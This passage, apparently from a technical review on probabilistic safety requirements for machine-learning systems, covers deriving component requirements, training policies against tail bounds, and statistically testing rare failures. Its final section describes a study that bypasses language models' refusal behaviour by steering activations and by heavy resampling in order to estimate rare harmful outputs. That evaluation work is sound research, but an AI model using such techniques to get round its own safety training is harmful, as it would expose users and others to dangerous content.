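|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10% | 5% | 60% |
| Clear | 90% | 1% | 20% |

If the detector is miscalibrated in a share p₁ of foggy runs and p₂ of clear ones, the requirement works out as

0.055p₁ + 0.171p₂ ≤ 0.036.

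The requirement allows a detector to be miscalibrated in 21% of clear runs if it is always calibrated in fog, or in 65% of foggy runs if it is always calibrated in clear weather. At that 65% limit, the system fails in 41% of foggy runs. As with the foggy car, the requirement allows failures to be concentrated in fog. A separate bound of 0.05 for fog would allow no miscalibration there.

### A predictor for a car

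Deglurkar and colleagues applied the method to the driving system with 12,452 data points from real traffic in Boston and Singapore. The component was a neural network that predicts where the nearest road user will go and outputs an uncertainty from 0 to 1. They sorted the data by whether that road user was within 5 metres and by whether the prediction's average error was below a limit. Then they replaced the network's uncertainty with a series of values between 0 and 1, reran the planner and controller for each, and counted how often the cost exceeded the threshold. Testing each value took about 15 minutes on a graphics processor.

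One planner gave the other road user more room when the predictor was less certain. Extra room improves the distance-based cost but worsens the weighted driving score. A requirement derived from the distance-based cost therefore allows the predictor to output high uncertainty often, while one derived from the driving score does not.

If reporting more uncertainty always leads to fewer failures, a predictor can meet the first requirement most easily by always reporting maximum uncertainty, whatever it has learned. The inequality limits the predictor's outputs according to what the planner does with them, so accurate uncertainty estimates help only if the planner uses them. A designer could rule out this solution by also imposing the second requirement.

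Another planner was meant to fall back on keeping its lane when the predictor was unsure. If σ is the stated uncertainty, it minimised

σ · (collision + distance from goal) + (lane position + heading + control effort) / (1 − σ),

with a fixed weight on each term. Its failure rate was mostly U-shaped, lowest at a σ of roughly 0.5. The formula suggests why. Relative to the first group of terms, the second has a weight proportional to 1 / (σ(1 − σ)), which is 4 at σ = 0.5 and about 11 at both 0.1 and 0.9. The planner thus clings to its lane when the predictor is very unsure and also when it is very sure. A requirement derived from these failure rates would favour a predictor that always states middling uncertainty, which is a good reason to redesign the planner before specifying the predictor.

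Deglurkar and colleagues reported the failure rates for each case but did not set α and calculate a limit for the predictor.

### A detector for runways

The second case is a system that warns pilots who are about to land when a vehicle may be on the runway. A neural network detects objects in images from cameras on a Boeing aircraft and gives each detection a confidence score. A tracker links detections of the same object over time and estimates the probability that the object exists.

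Here l was the detector's calibration error over the life of a track, meaning the average gap between its confidence and the share of its detections that were correct. The researchers compared three trackers that use the confidence scores. The simplest uses each score unchanged, and the other two use the mean and variance of recent scores. The data came from 12 landing test scenarios, each lasting several minutes.

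The failure rate rose with the calibration error, most sharply for the simplest tracker. With the other two, the detector can therefore be badly calibrated more often, as with the better tracker in the worked example. The comparison between trackers is more convincing than the individual rates, because tracks from the same landing share the same light, weather and vehicles, and there were only 12 test conditions.

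The paper's separate measure of robustness uses the expected cost, and the trackers ranked differently on it. The researchers brightened and darkened the images and recorded the share of the brightness range over which the average cost stayed below a limit. When the cost was the rate of missed objects, a fourth tracker, which ignores confidence scores, stayed within the limit over 93% of the range. Of the three that use confidence scores, the best did so over 82% and the simplest over 22%.

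### Searching for acceptable components

Katz and colleagues simulate the whole system instead of splitting its failure probability into cases. They replace the real perception component with a stand-in whose characteristics they can set, such as its detection range. The requirement is then the set of all settings η with

P_fail(η) < γ,

where P_fail(η) is the probability that an episode fails and γ plays the part of α. A designer can trade one characteristic against another, for example range against field of view, as long as the combination stays in the set.

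For the pendulum, the stand-in adds random errors to the true angle and speed of rotation, and the two characteristics are the standard deviations of those errors. With γ = 0.1, the researchers first found the set by brute force, running 10,000 episodes at each point of a 21 × 21 grid, or 4.4 million in total. They then identified most of the set with 5,000 episodes in total, about 0.1% as many, using a standard method that assumes similar settings have similar failure probabilities.

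Their own method went further by choosing a setting for each episode and sharing results between neighbouring settings. Ten successes at one setting counted as somewhat fewer at the next. The method identified most of the set after 500 episodes, but after 2,000 it had wrongly accepted two settings. Sharing is risky where the failure probability changes quickly, because good results on one side of the boundary can make a bad setting on the other side look acceptable. A refined version therefore learns from the data how far to share results at each setting.

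The second application was a camera system for avoiding other aircraft. Two of its three characteristics described how the probability of detection falls with distance, and the third was the width of the field of view. The full grid had 3,528 combinations, so brute force took about 35 million simulated encounters. The refined method again needed the fewest encounters, and at least 95% of the combinations it accepted were in fact acceptable.

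The limit of γ = 0.3 on near mid-air collisions is stricter than it looks because it applies per encounter, not per flight. Corso and colleagues took the encounters from a model, and every encounter in their test set ended in a near mid-air collision unless the aircraft took action. If an aircraft had one such encounter every 100,000 flight hours, the limit would allow one near mid-air collision about every 333,000 flight hours.

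### From a taxi operation to a single image

When the rest of the system is simple enough, an engineer can calculate the requirement without any simulation. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* does this for the detector that looks for a certain sign while an aircraft taxis. The safety analysis allows missed signs a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, and the paper halves this because an average flight meets two signs. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if at least six show it, so it fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has the same chance m of a miss, independently of the others, the requirement is

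Σ (from k = 7 to 12) C(12, k) · mᵏ(1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ < 2 × 10⁻⁴,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. This holds for m up to about 0.124, and the paper sets the requirement at 0.1. The detector may therefore miss the sign in a tenth of images, and the system will still miss it in only about one taxi operation in 20,000.

Glare might instead spoil 1% of taxi operations and make the detector miss the sign in 90% of images during them. If the detector misses 9.2% of images in the other operations, its overall miss rate is still 0.1. But the system then misses the sign in nearly every operation with glare, or about once in 100 operations overall, which is fifty times the limit. Both detectors meet the requirement of 0.1 per image, but the system is about 200 times as likely to fail with the second as with the first.

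### Do the failure rates carry over?

Glare is a problem because the miss rate per image leaves out whether misses occur together, which affects the outcome. The case-by-case method has the same weakness. The formula is an identity for any given component, but a requirement for a new component relies on failure rates that engineers measured with an old one. Those rates apply to the new component only if, within each scenario, l captures everything about the component that affects whether the cost exceeds the threshold.

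The calibration error in the runway study probably doesn't, because it is the same for a detector that is too confident as for one that is not confident enough. Suppose the 30% in the worked example came from a detector that was overconfident in half of its miscalibrated runs, where the system failed 55% of the time, and underconfident in the other half, where it failed 5% of the time. A new detector is miscalibrated in only 10% of runs, within the limit of 10.7%, but it is always overconfident. The system then fails in

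0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 7.3%

of runs, which breaks the bound. The designer could fix this by treating overconfidence and underconfidence as separate cases. A more cautious designer could use the higher rate of 55% for both, which would limit miscalibration to 5.7% of runs.

The driving study can also give the wrong failure rate for a level of uncertainty, because the researchers assigned each level to every traffic situation in the data, easy or hard. A good predictor outputs high uncertainty mainly in hard situations. Suppose half of the situations are easy and never lead to a failure, and the other half are hard and lead to a failure in 10% of runs. Assigning high uncertainty to all of them gives a failure rate of 5%. But if the real predictor outputs high uncertainty only in the hard half, the formula should use 10%. Sorting situations by difficulty would remove the discrepancy, but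 the study sorted them only by distance and prediction error.

Adding variables makes the assumption safer but splits the data into more cases, with fewer runs in each. Deglurkar and colleagues warn against the extreme where z is the system's complete input and l is everything the component reports. The inequality would still be true, but it would no longer be a meaningful requirement on the component.

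Katz and colleagues face the same question about their stand-ins. In the pendulum test, the errors average zero and don't depend on the angle, so the stand-in can't represent a network that tends to estimate that a leaning pendulum is upright, which is the dangerous kind of error. For the aircraft, they chose the stand-in's detection probabilities so that the real networks did at least as well at every distance. In 200 encounters, the stand-ins had more near mid-air collisions than the networks they replaced, and the trends in safety stayed the same. That supports the requirement for those networks, but not for one that, say, misses aircraft against cloud.

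The mix of scenarios can change too. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery drone whose vision network learned from daytime images but has to work at night. New conditions can alter how often each scenario occurs, how the component behaves in it and how well the rest of the system copes. The component can also change the mix. A car with a slow detector brakes late and ends up close to other road users more often, so P(z) depends on the detector as well as the roads. Deglurkar and colleagues treat each plan as a single decision without such feedback, which they name as a limitation. Katz and colleagues avoid this limitation by simulating whole episodes.

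Running the complete system with the new component is the most direct check, but ordinary runs may miss the problem. Damera and colleagues ran one of the 88 unsafe controllers in 30 standard episodes, and it stayed a safe distance from the worker in all of them. They then searched for conditions in which the other components were close to the worst their contracts allowed. Under those conditions, the controller came too close in 6 of 22 episodes, once to within 0.14 metres, although every other component had met its contract.

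## Can a system be trained to meet the bound?

Standard algorithms for safe reinforcement learning limit the average cost. A bound on the probability of high cost is harder to train for because it depends on the cost accumulated over the whole episode.

Suppose a robot with a cost threshold of 25 reaches rough ground that costs 20 to cross, and the way around is slow. If its cost so far is 3, it can cross. If its cost so far is 10, crossing would push the episode over the threshold. A policy that chooses by location alone will choose wrongly in one of these cases. Under a limit on average cost, the earlier cost wouldn't matter, since crossing adds 20 either way. Finding an acceptable policy is also harder under the probability bound, because the acceptable policies can fall into separate groups, as the braking settings did.

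### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The most direct remedy is to give the policy another input, the remaining budget b, which starts at c and falls by the cost of each step. Let q(s, b) be the probability that the budget is below zero at the end of the episode, given the current state s (including the time left) and the remaining budget b. If the policy takes action a, and x is the cost of that step, then

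q(s, b) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − x),

with the sum over all possible next states s′. At the end of the episode, q is 1 if b is below zero and 0 otherwise.

For example, a robot has two parcels left to carry, each worth 20 and each with a 10% chance of breaking. The threshold is 25 and nothing has broken yet. If the first parcel breaks, the remaining budget is 5, and the probability of exceeding the threshold is 0.1. If it survives, that probability is 0. So at the start

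q = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.01.

The exceedance probability is now the average of a cost that is 1 if an episode ends with a negative budget and 0 otherwise. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, rounds the budget to a manageable number of levels and allows the policy to randomize its actions, the linear program for average budgets also works here, though with many more states. The extra input also allows a policy to stop avoiding costs once the budget is used up.

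### Learning with unknown probabilities

Designers usually have to estimate the transition probabilities from data, and an error in them can make an unsafe policy look safe. Running separate test episodes for each policy isn't practical when there are many policies. The battery model that Lu and Yi use has 176 states and 5 actions, which gives about 10¹²³ policies even without the budget as an input.

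Their method checks all policies with the same data. For every state and action, it samples next states from a simulator and identifies the transition probabilities that are plausible given the sample. It then runs the recursion for q with the worst plausible probabilities at every step. This gives an upper limit on a policy's exceedance probability, which they call a Bellman distributional certificate. With high confidence, the limit holds for every policy at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. The method returns the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose certificate is at least a small margin below α, or reports that it found none.

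Let H be the effective length of an episode, which is 1/(1 − γ) if each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the method needs

|S| · |A| · (H³/ε² + H/ρ²)

simulated transitions. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the loss of return that the designer will tolerate. The learned policy has to meet the bound α itself, but Lu and Yi compare its return with that of the best policy whose exceedance probability is at most α − ρ. They also prove that no method can manage with fewer transitions in the worst case, again apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

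The first term is the same as for learning without any constraint, and the second comes from certifying the tail bound. The two terms are equal when ε = ρH. Since rewards are at most 1 per step, H is the largest possible return. Certifying the bound with a margin of 0.01 therefore takes roughly as much data as finding a policy whose return falls short of the best policy's by at most 1% of H. This supports the claim that tail bounds need not require much more data than averages.

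However, the assumptions are demanding. The designer must know the reward and cost of every step, have a simulator that can start from any state, and know a small upper limit on the number of states each action can lead to. The battery meets the last condition because its next state depends only on which of four load levels comes next, but a walking robot does not, since its joints can end up in a continuum of positions.

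Rounding also makes the check somewhat more cautious, because the method rounds step costs up and the starting budget down. A policy whose cost often ends just below the threshold may therefore fail the check no matter how much data there is, and training for return tends to produce such policies.

### Data and computing time

Lu and Yi's guarantee relies on a planner that finds the best policy among those that pass the check. They prove that an exact version of this task is NP-hard, even with known transitions. No known method always solves such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

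The proof uses the knapsack problem, where the task is to pick the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. In the proof, a robot passes the items one by one and takes or leaves each. An item's value is its reward, its weight is its cost, and the bag's capacity is the threshold. Finding the robot's best policy that makes no random choices then means solving the knapsack problem.

An average budget would be just as hard here if policies could not randomise, since nothing else in the example is random. But taking an item half the time adds only half the item's weight to the average, so allowing random policies turns the problem into a linear program. Randomising doesn't remove the difficulty under a tail bound, because the best random policy would take everything in a fraction α of episodes and still have to solve the knapsack problem in the rest.

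In the battery experiment, Lu and Yi avoided the difficulty by choosing among 145 simple policies. With up to 1,000 samples for each of the 880 combinations of state and action, the method never returned a policy. With 1,500 it returned one in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best of the 145 in every trial. All 599 policies it returned across sample sizes met the bound.

A learner restricted to the average-cost budget from Markov's inequality returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples and needed 20,000 to return one in every trial. That budget was 0.045, compared with a threshold of 0.3, and a tight budget leaves little room for estimation error, so the result doesn't show that average budgets need more data in general.

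That budget lowered the return by only 0.2% on the battery, but by much more in a second, artificial problem, in which the learner chose between a safe and a risky action at each of eight points. With α = 0.13, the tail-bound method reached an average return of 4.40, within 0.1% of the best possible for policies of that kind. The average budget gave 3.91, or 11% less. The tail-bound method returned a safe policy in all 150 trials with 5,000 or more samples per combination, but it needed eight million to reach the return of 4.40.

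### Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps

For systems too complex for such a certificate, designers can replace the tail bound with a stricter average. The simplest case is a robot that must not have a single unsafe step in an episode. If N is the number of unsafe steps, Markov's inequality gives

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most α, then the probability of at least one unsafe step is also at most α. This expectation is an average of costs summed over steps, so standard algorithms can train a system to limit it.

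This limit is stricter when failures last longer. If a robot that leaves its safe range stays outside for 50 steps on average, a limit of 0.1 on E[N] permits a failure in only one episode out of 500. Ending each training episode at the first unsafe step would remove this extra strictness, since N could never exceed 1, but the robot would get no practice at recovering.

A designer could also limit the probability of failure separately for each action. In *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) do this for every output of a model, using an optimisation step that chooses the output. They estimate the probability of a violation from extra data with safety labels, and prove that the amount of data required is inversely proportional to the permitted probability. Using the union bound to keep the probability of a violation during a 500-step episode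 to at most 0.1 requires a limit of 0.0002 per step, and so 500 times as much of this data as a limit of 0.1 on a single output.

### A humanoid and a drone

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its posture. When squatting, for instance, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. The drone had to fly to changing targets while staying at least 0.1 metres from obstacles and from the edge of the arena. The permitted probability of at least one unsafe time step in a ten-second episode was 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone.

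They first tried to train on this probability directly, but learning tended to stall. They suspect the signal was too sparse, since each episode of 500 or 1,000 decisions gives only one yes-or-no result. So they limited the expected number of unsafe steps instead, and added a small cost for coming close to a limit.

Each policy update starts from the change PPO would make without any constraint. If the estimated effect on safety is acceptable, the method makes that change. Otherwise it makes the nearest acceptable change. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, any violation of the constraint during training stays small if the estimates have little bias and come from enough episodes. They acknowledge that the experiments used fewer episodes than the theory requires, and that they have no tight limit on the bias.

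Training also discounted costs by a factor of 0.99 per step, which worked better in practice but removes the guarantee. An unsafe step at the end of a 500-step episode then counts as 0.0066 of a step, while the discounted allowance for the whole episode is about 0.02. A humanoid that otherwise stayed well within its limits could have an unsafe step at the end of every episode and still satisfy the constraint. Mestres and colleagues give a formula for how far discounting weakens the bound. With these values, it limits the exceedance probability to 3, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. They also describe how reducing the allowance would restore the bound. Here it would have to be about 30 times smaller.

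The policies did become safer. Mestres and colleagues plot the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step over five training runs, and describe the results in words rather than percentages:

| Task | Compared with | Safety | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | PPO without a constraint | far fewer violations | similar in the end |
| Squatting | CPO | better | better |
| Squatting | PPO-Lagrangian | better | very similar |
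| Squatting | PPO with a well-chosen penalty | similar | similar |
| Drone | PPO with safety penalties | better | comparable |

PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its penalty on cost during training. Like CPO and the new method, it limits an average, so these comparisons don't show whether a tail bound works better than a bound on an average. A fixed penalty did as well on squatting once the researchers found the right weight, which suggests that the main advantage is not having to search for that weight. On the drone, raising the penalties made PPO's training unstable.

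The policies also ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles that moved towards it. These demonstrations did not measure how often the robots fail.

### Smoothing the step

An algorithm can train for the exceedance probability itself by estimating how it changes with the policy's settings. If h(C) is 1 for an episode that exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the exceedance probability is

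∇P(C > c) = E[ h(C) · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy takes action aₜ in state sₜ, and the sum runs over the steps of the episode. Following this gradient downhill makes the actions in failed episodes less likely. But episodes below the threshold contribute nothing, so when failures are rare there is little to learn from.

Designers can therefore replace h with a function g that rises gradually, so that g is already positive at a cost of 24. If g is never below h, limiting E[g(C)] to α guarantees the tail bound. A logistic curve centred on the threshold doesn't meet this condition, because it is only 1/2 there. Limiting its average to α guarantees only that the exceedance probability is at most 2α, so the designer has to limit the average to α/2 to guarantee the original bound.

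A ramp that starts at some cost η below the threshold and reaches 1 at c does satisfy it:

g(C) = max(C − η, 0) / (c − η).

Requiring E[g(C)] ≤ α and rearranging gives η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/α ≤ c, which is the limit on CVaR if the designer chooses the best η. The ramp g keeps rising above c, so one failure with a very high cost can add as much to E[g(C)] as many mild ones. Training can also fail to meet the limit, as in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks, where tails stayed over budget.

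### Switching between return and safety

SteinGate, the method of Chemingui and colleagues, doesn't fit a model to the worst episodes. It divides each episode's cost by the threshold and cuts the result off at 1, so all failures count the same. The designer specifies a reference distribution for these values, with a minimum share of episodes at 0, a maximum share of failures and a preferred shape in between. After each batch of episodes, the software calculates

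U = E_ref[h] + λ · D.

E_ref[h] is the average of a smoothed h under the reference distribution, D measures how far the batch departs from that distribution, and λ sets how much departures count. D rises when the batch has more failures than the reference allows, but not when it has fewer. For values between 0 and 1, D uses a kernelized Stein discrepancy, which requires only the observed costs and a formula for the reference shape.

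If U is within a chosen limit, the next CPO update optimizes return. Otherwise, it only reduces cost.

Chemingui and colleagues compared SteinGate with CPO alone, Saute, Simmer and EVO. Saute includes the remaining budget in the policy's input, Simmer does the same but varies the budget during training, and EVO fits a statistical model to extreme costs. The table gives the share of episodes in the last fifth of training that had a cost above 25, with the average return of the other episodes in brackets.

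| Task | CPO | Saute | Simmer | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 74.2% (19.2) | 43.7% (14.3) | 14.2% (12.3) | 1.2% (3.7) | 1.3% (9.8) |
| PointCircle1 | 22.5% (47.2) | 0.8% (41.3) | 8.5% (40.8) | 1.0% (44.3) | 0.8% (46.2) |
| CarGoal1 | 74.3% (22.9) | 42.5% (17.5) | 30.2% (15.6) | 0.3% (3.2) | 0.2% (12.7) |
| CarCircle1 | 42.2% (18.2) | 0.2% (14.3) | 2.3% (14.5) | 0.5% (15.6) | 0.3% (16.8) |

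SteinGate and EVO would both have met a bound of 0.05 on these episodes, but SteinGate's return was about three to four times EVO's on the two Goal tasks. Saute exceeded the threshold in more than 40% of episodes on those tasks, so giving the policy its remaining budget as input isn't enough by itself. SteinGate's return might have been higher if it had failed more often, since a bound of α = 0.05 would have allowed four times as many failures on PointGoal1.

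With a stricter threshold of 10 on PointGoal1, SteinGate's average cost stayed around the threshold, so many episodes probably exceeded it. A more cautious reference distribution left costs about the same on that task but lowered the return.

Chemingui and colleagues prove that an update keeps the average of the smoothed h within its limit, with high probability, if λ is large enough for the size of the policy change. But the necessary λ depends partly on the new policy, which doesn't exist until after the update. The batches are also small. In one test, SteinGate kept costs under control with only eight episodes per batch, but a policy that fails 5% of the time has no failures in two-thirds of such batches. A single batch is therefore too small to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 1% rate. The low rates in the table come from repeated, cautious correction, not from measuring the exceedance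 probability.

### From a trained policy to a stated probability

Of these methods, only Lu and Yi's certificate establishes the stated probability as part of learning, and it does so for small, well-understood systems. An undiscounted limit on unsafe steps and a limit on CVaR each imply the tail bound if the finished policy meets them, but training doesn't ensure that it will. The evidence for SteinGate and for the humanoid and drone policies is that failures became rarer in experiments.

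Lu and Yi's second method combines training of this kind with a separate check. The training follows the gradient of the exceedance probability, so it needs neither estimated transition probabilities nor a planner. In theory, it settles near a policy that small changes would not improve, which may be much worse than the best policy. The method then runs the chosen policy on fresh episodes and accepts it only if the observed failure rate plus a margin is at most α.

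They tried it on the artificial problem with α = 0.13 and tightened the limit to 0.123 during training to leave room for error. After 168 million training episodes, they ran the chosen policy for another 602,267. It failed in 12.62% of them, and it passed because this rate was still below 13% after adding a margin of error of 0.175 percentage points. Its return was 5% below that of the best random policy they could find. The check doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, so a designer could also apply it to a policy from SteinGate.

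## What evidence shows that a system meets the bound?

The most direct way to check a tail bound is to run the finished system many times and count the failures. Suppose its true exceedance probability is p. If the runs are independent, n runs in a row stay at or below the threshold with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that breaks the bound has a p above α, so it gets through with a probability below (1 − α)ⁿ. A tester who certifies only systems without a single failure therefore needs

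(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With α = δ = 0.05, this gives the 59 runs mentioned earlier. Lowering α to 0.001 raises the number to 2,995. For small α, the number is close to ln(1/δ)/α, or about 3/α at 95% confidence. Making α ten times smaller takes ten times as many runs, but raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many.

A system can meet the bound and still be likely to fail the test. One with p = 0.0005, half the permitted value, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, a system would need a p of about one-sixtieth of the permitted value.

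Testers can fix this by allowing some failures and running longer. If k of n runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson method takes as its upper limit the value ε that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · εʲ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ.

The left side is the probability that a system with exceedance probability ε fails at most k times. A system with a higher exceedance probability would fail at most k times with probability less than δ. The table gives the number of runs needed to support α = 0.001 at 95% confidence.

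| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a system with p = 0.0005 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% |

The tester has to fix both numbers beforehand. If a team restarts the 59-run test after every failure and allows itself ten attempts, a system just above the 5% limit has about a 39% chance of passing.

The same formula can produce a threshold as well as check one. After 59 independent runs, the highest observed cost is, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on the 0.95-quantile of cost. The designer can then decide whether that cost is acceptable. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes this way of setting a threshold as a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching guarantees to predictions.

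### Very small bounds

One copy of the system would take 342,000 years to accumulate the three billion failure-free hours needed to support aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a similar requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

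Engineers can also try to shorten testing by recording how quickly the failure rate drops as they fix faults, then fitting a curve and extrapolating. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. According to the fitted curve, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take 340,000 years.

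Testing first finds the faults that cause errors most often, so progress slows as testing continues. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failures can rule that out. The problem is worse for a neural network, because retraining it to correct one mistake can change its behaviour everywhere.

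The number of uses matters more than calendar time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a month, and testing an input takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing at that speed would save no time. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

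Data from large fleets can establish bounds that no laboratory test could. The earlier example of a passenger's yearly risk led to α = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per trip, and showing that a system meets this bound takes about 15 million trips without a failure. A fleet of 2,000 taxis that each make 20 trips a day would complete that many in just over a year. Littlewood and Strigini give a real example from telephony, where records from many installed switches reportedly showed that the Bell system met its limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990.

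However, fleet evidence arrives after passengers have taken the risk, and it applies to the software and roads of that year. If the company updates the software every month, no version will complete the 15 million trips, so the company has to argue that the versions are similar enough to count together.

### What can prior evidence add?

Engineers rarely start from nothing, and Bayesian statistics allows them to combine earlier evidence with a test. Littlewood and Strigini describe the engineer's belief about the failure rate before the test by two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

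((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

An engineer with no prior knowledge of a system can estimate its probability of running another t hours without failure as t₀ / (t₀ + t), where t₀ is the number of hours it has already run without failure. By this estimate, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000.

Suppose the engineer wants even odds of the system surviving a million hours and can test it for only a thousand. With a = 1, the median time to failure after the test is b + t₀, so b has to be 999,000. Since b is also the median before the test, the engineer must already believe the system has even odds of surviving 999,000 hours, and the test adds only 1,000 hours to that median.

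A good track record doesn't justify such a strong belief. If a development method has met its target in all n previous projects, and the engineer started with no opinion of it, the probability of success in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of missing the target is still one in twelve. This estimate also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

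A mathematical proof could support a much stronger belief, but it applies to a model of the system and its surroundings. The proof may contain an error, or the model may leave out something that matters. Other safety analyses can be wrong for the same reasons. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting claims of very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

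Even a small chance of error can determine the result. Suppose an analysis puts the failure rate at 10⁻⁹ per hour, and there is a 1% chance that it contains a mistake and the true rate is 10⁻⁵. The expected rate is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

a hundred times the calculated figure. Refining the analysis to show 10⁻¹⁰ would make almost no difference to this number. Finding a way to catch the mistake would.

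### Redundancy and independence

Redundancy seems to offer small probabilities cheaply. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on every output. Each version fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per execution, and the system fails only if at least two versions do. If they fail independently, that probability is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²,

or about 10⁻⁸ for an hour with one execution per second. Testing can establish 10⁻⁶ per execution, since it takes about three million executions, and multiplication does the rest.

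But if the three versions always fail on the same inputs, voting does not reduce the probability of failure. The system then fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per execution, or 0.36% per hour, which is over 300,000 times higher than if the versions failed independently.

Experiments have not supported the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at 99% confidence. One reason is that separate teams make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give another reason, that some inputs are harder than others, which applies even if the teams have nothing in common.

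Two learned detectors illustrate this. Suppose each misses a pedestrian in 10% of foggy runs, independently of the other, and never misses one in clear weather. If 1% of runs are foggy, each detector fails in one run in 1,000. Independence would imply that both fail in one run in a million. In fact, both fail in

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

of runs, a hundred times as often.

A team also can't easily test for joint failures when they are rare. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they really fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a hundred years of testing will most likely include no joint failures. Redundancy can still make a system much safer, but it is hard to prove how much safer without directly testing for joint failures.

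### Making failures more common in simulation

In a simulator, engineers can make dangerous conditions more common than they really are and correct for this afterwards. This is importance sampling. If p(x) is the real probability of a run x, q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation, and h(x) is 1 when the run fails and 0 otherwise, then

P(C > c) = E_q[ h(x) · p(x)/q(x) ].

The more common the engineers made a kind of failure, the less each simulated case of it counts.

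Suppose a drone meets a violent crosswind in one flight in 10,000 and crashes in half of those flights. Engineers simulate 1,000 flights and add the crosswind to half of them. They see about 250 crashes and give each a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Their estimate of the crash probability is 250 × 0.0002/1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, which matches the true value. The relative standard error is about 5.5%. Ordinary simulation would need about 6.7 million flights to be as precise.

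But suppose low sun also makes the drone crash in one calm flight in 1,000, and nobody thought of this. The altered simulation has only 500 calm flights, so about 60% of the time it will include no such crash. The engineers will then report about 5 × 10⁻⁵ when the true probability is about 10⁻³. The method is still unbiased, because such a crash gets a large weight in the tests that include it, but a team that runs only one test can't average out the error.

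Importance sampling therefore requires engineers to know which conditions cause failures and how common those conditions really are. It also requires a simulator in which the system behaves as it does in reality. He et al. warn that a gap between simulation and reality can undermine a proof of safety.

### Rare harmful answers from language models

Language models avoid part of this problem because testers can run the exact system and calculate its probability of producing any given text. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer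 to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful, and with so many answers, even rare mistakes by this judge can distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often, at least on that model's answers.

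To avoid drawing 10,000 answers, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal. They drew 1,000 answers from this version and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. They also blended the unsafe version with the original, or switched back to the original partway through an answer, so that any answer the original could give remained possible.

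For most requests, the estimates agreed with the counts from 10,000 ordinary answers, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. But the counts can't confirm estimates much below 10⁻⁴, because at that probability a set of 10,000 answers contains one harmful answer on average, and 37% of such sets contain none.

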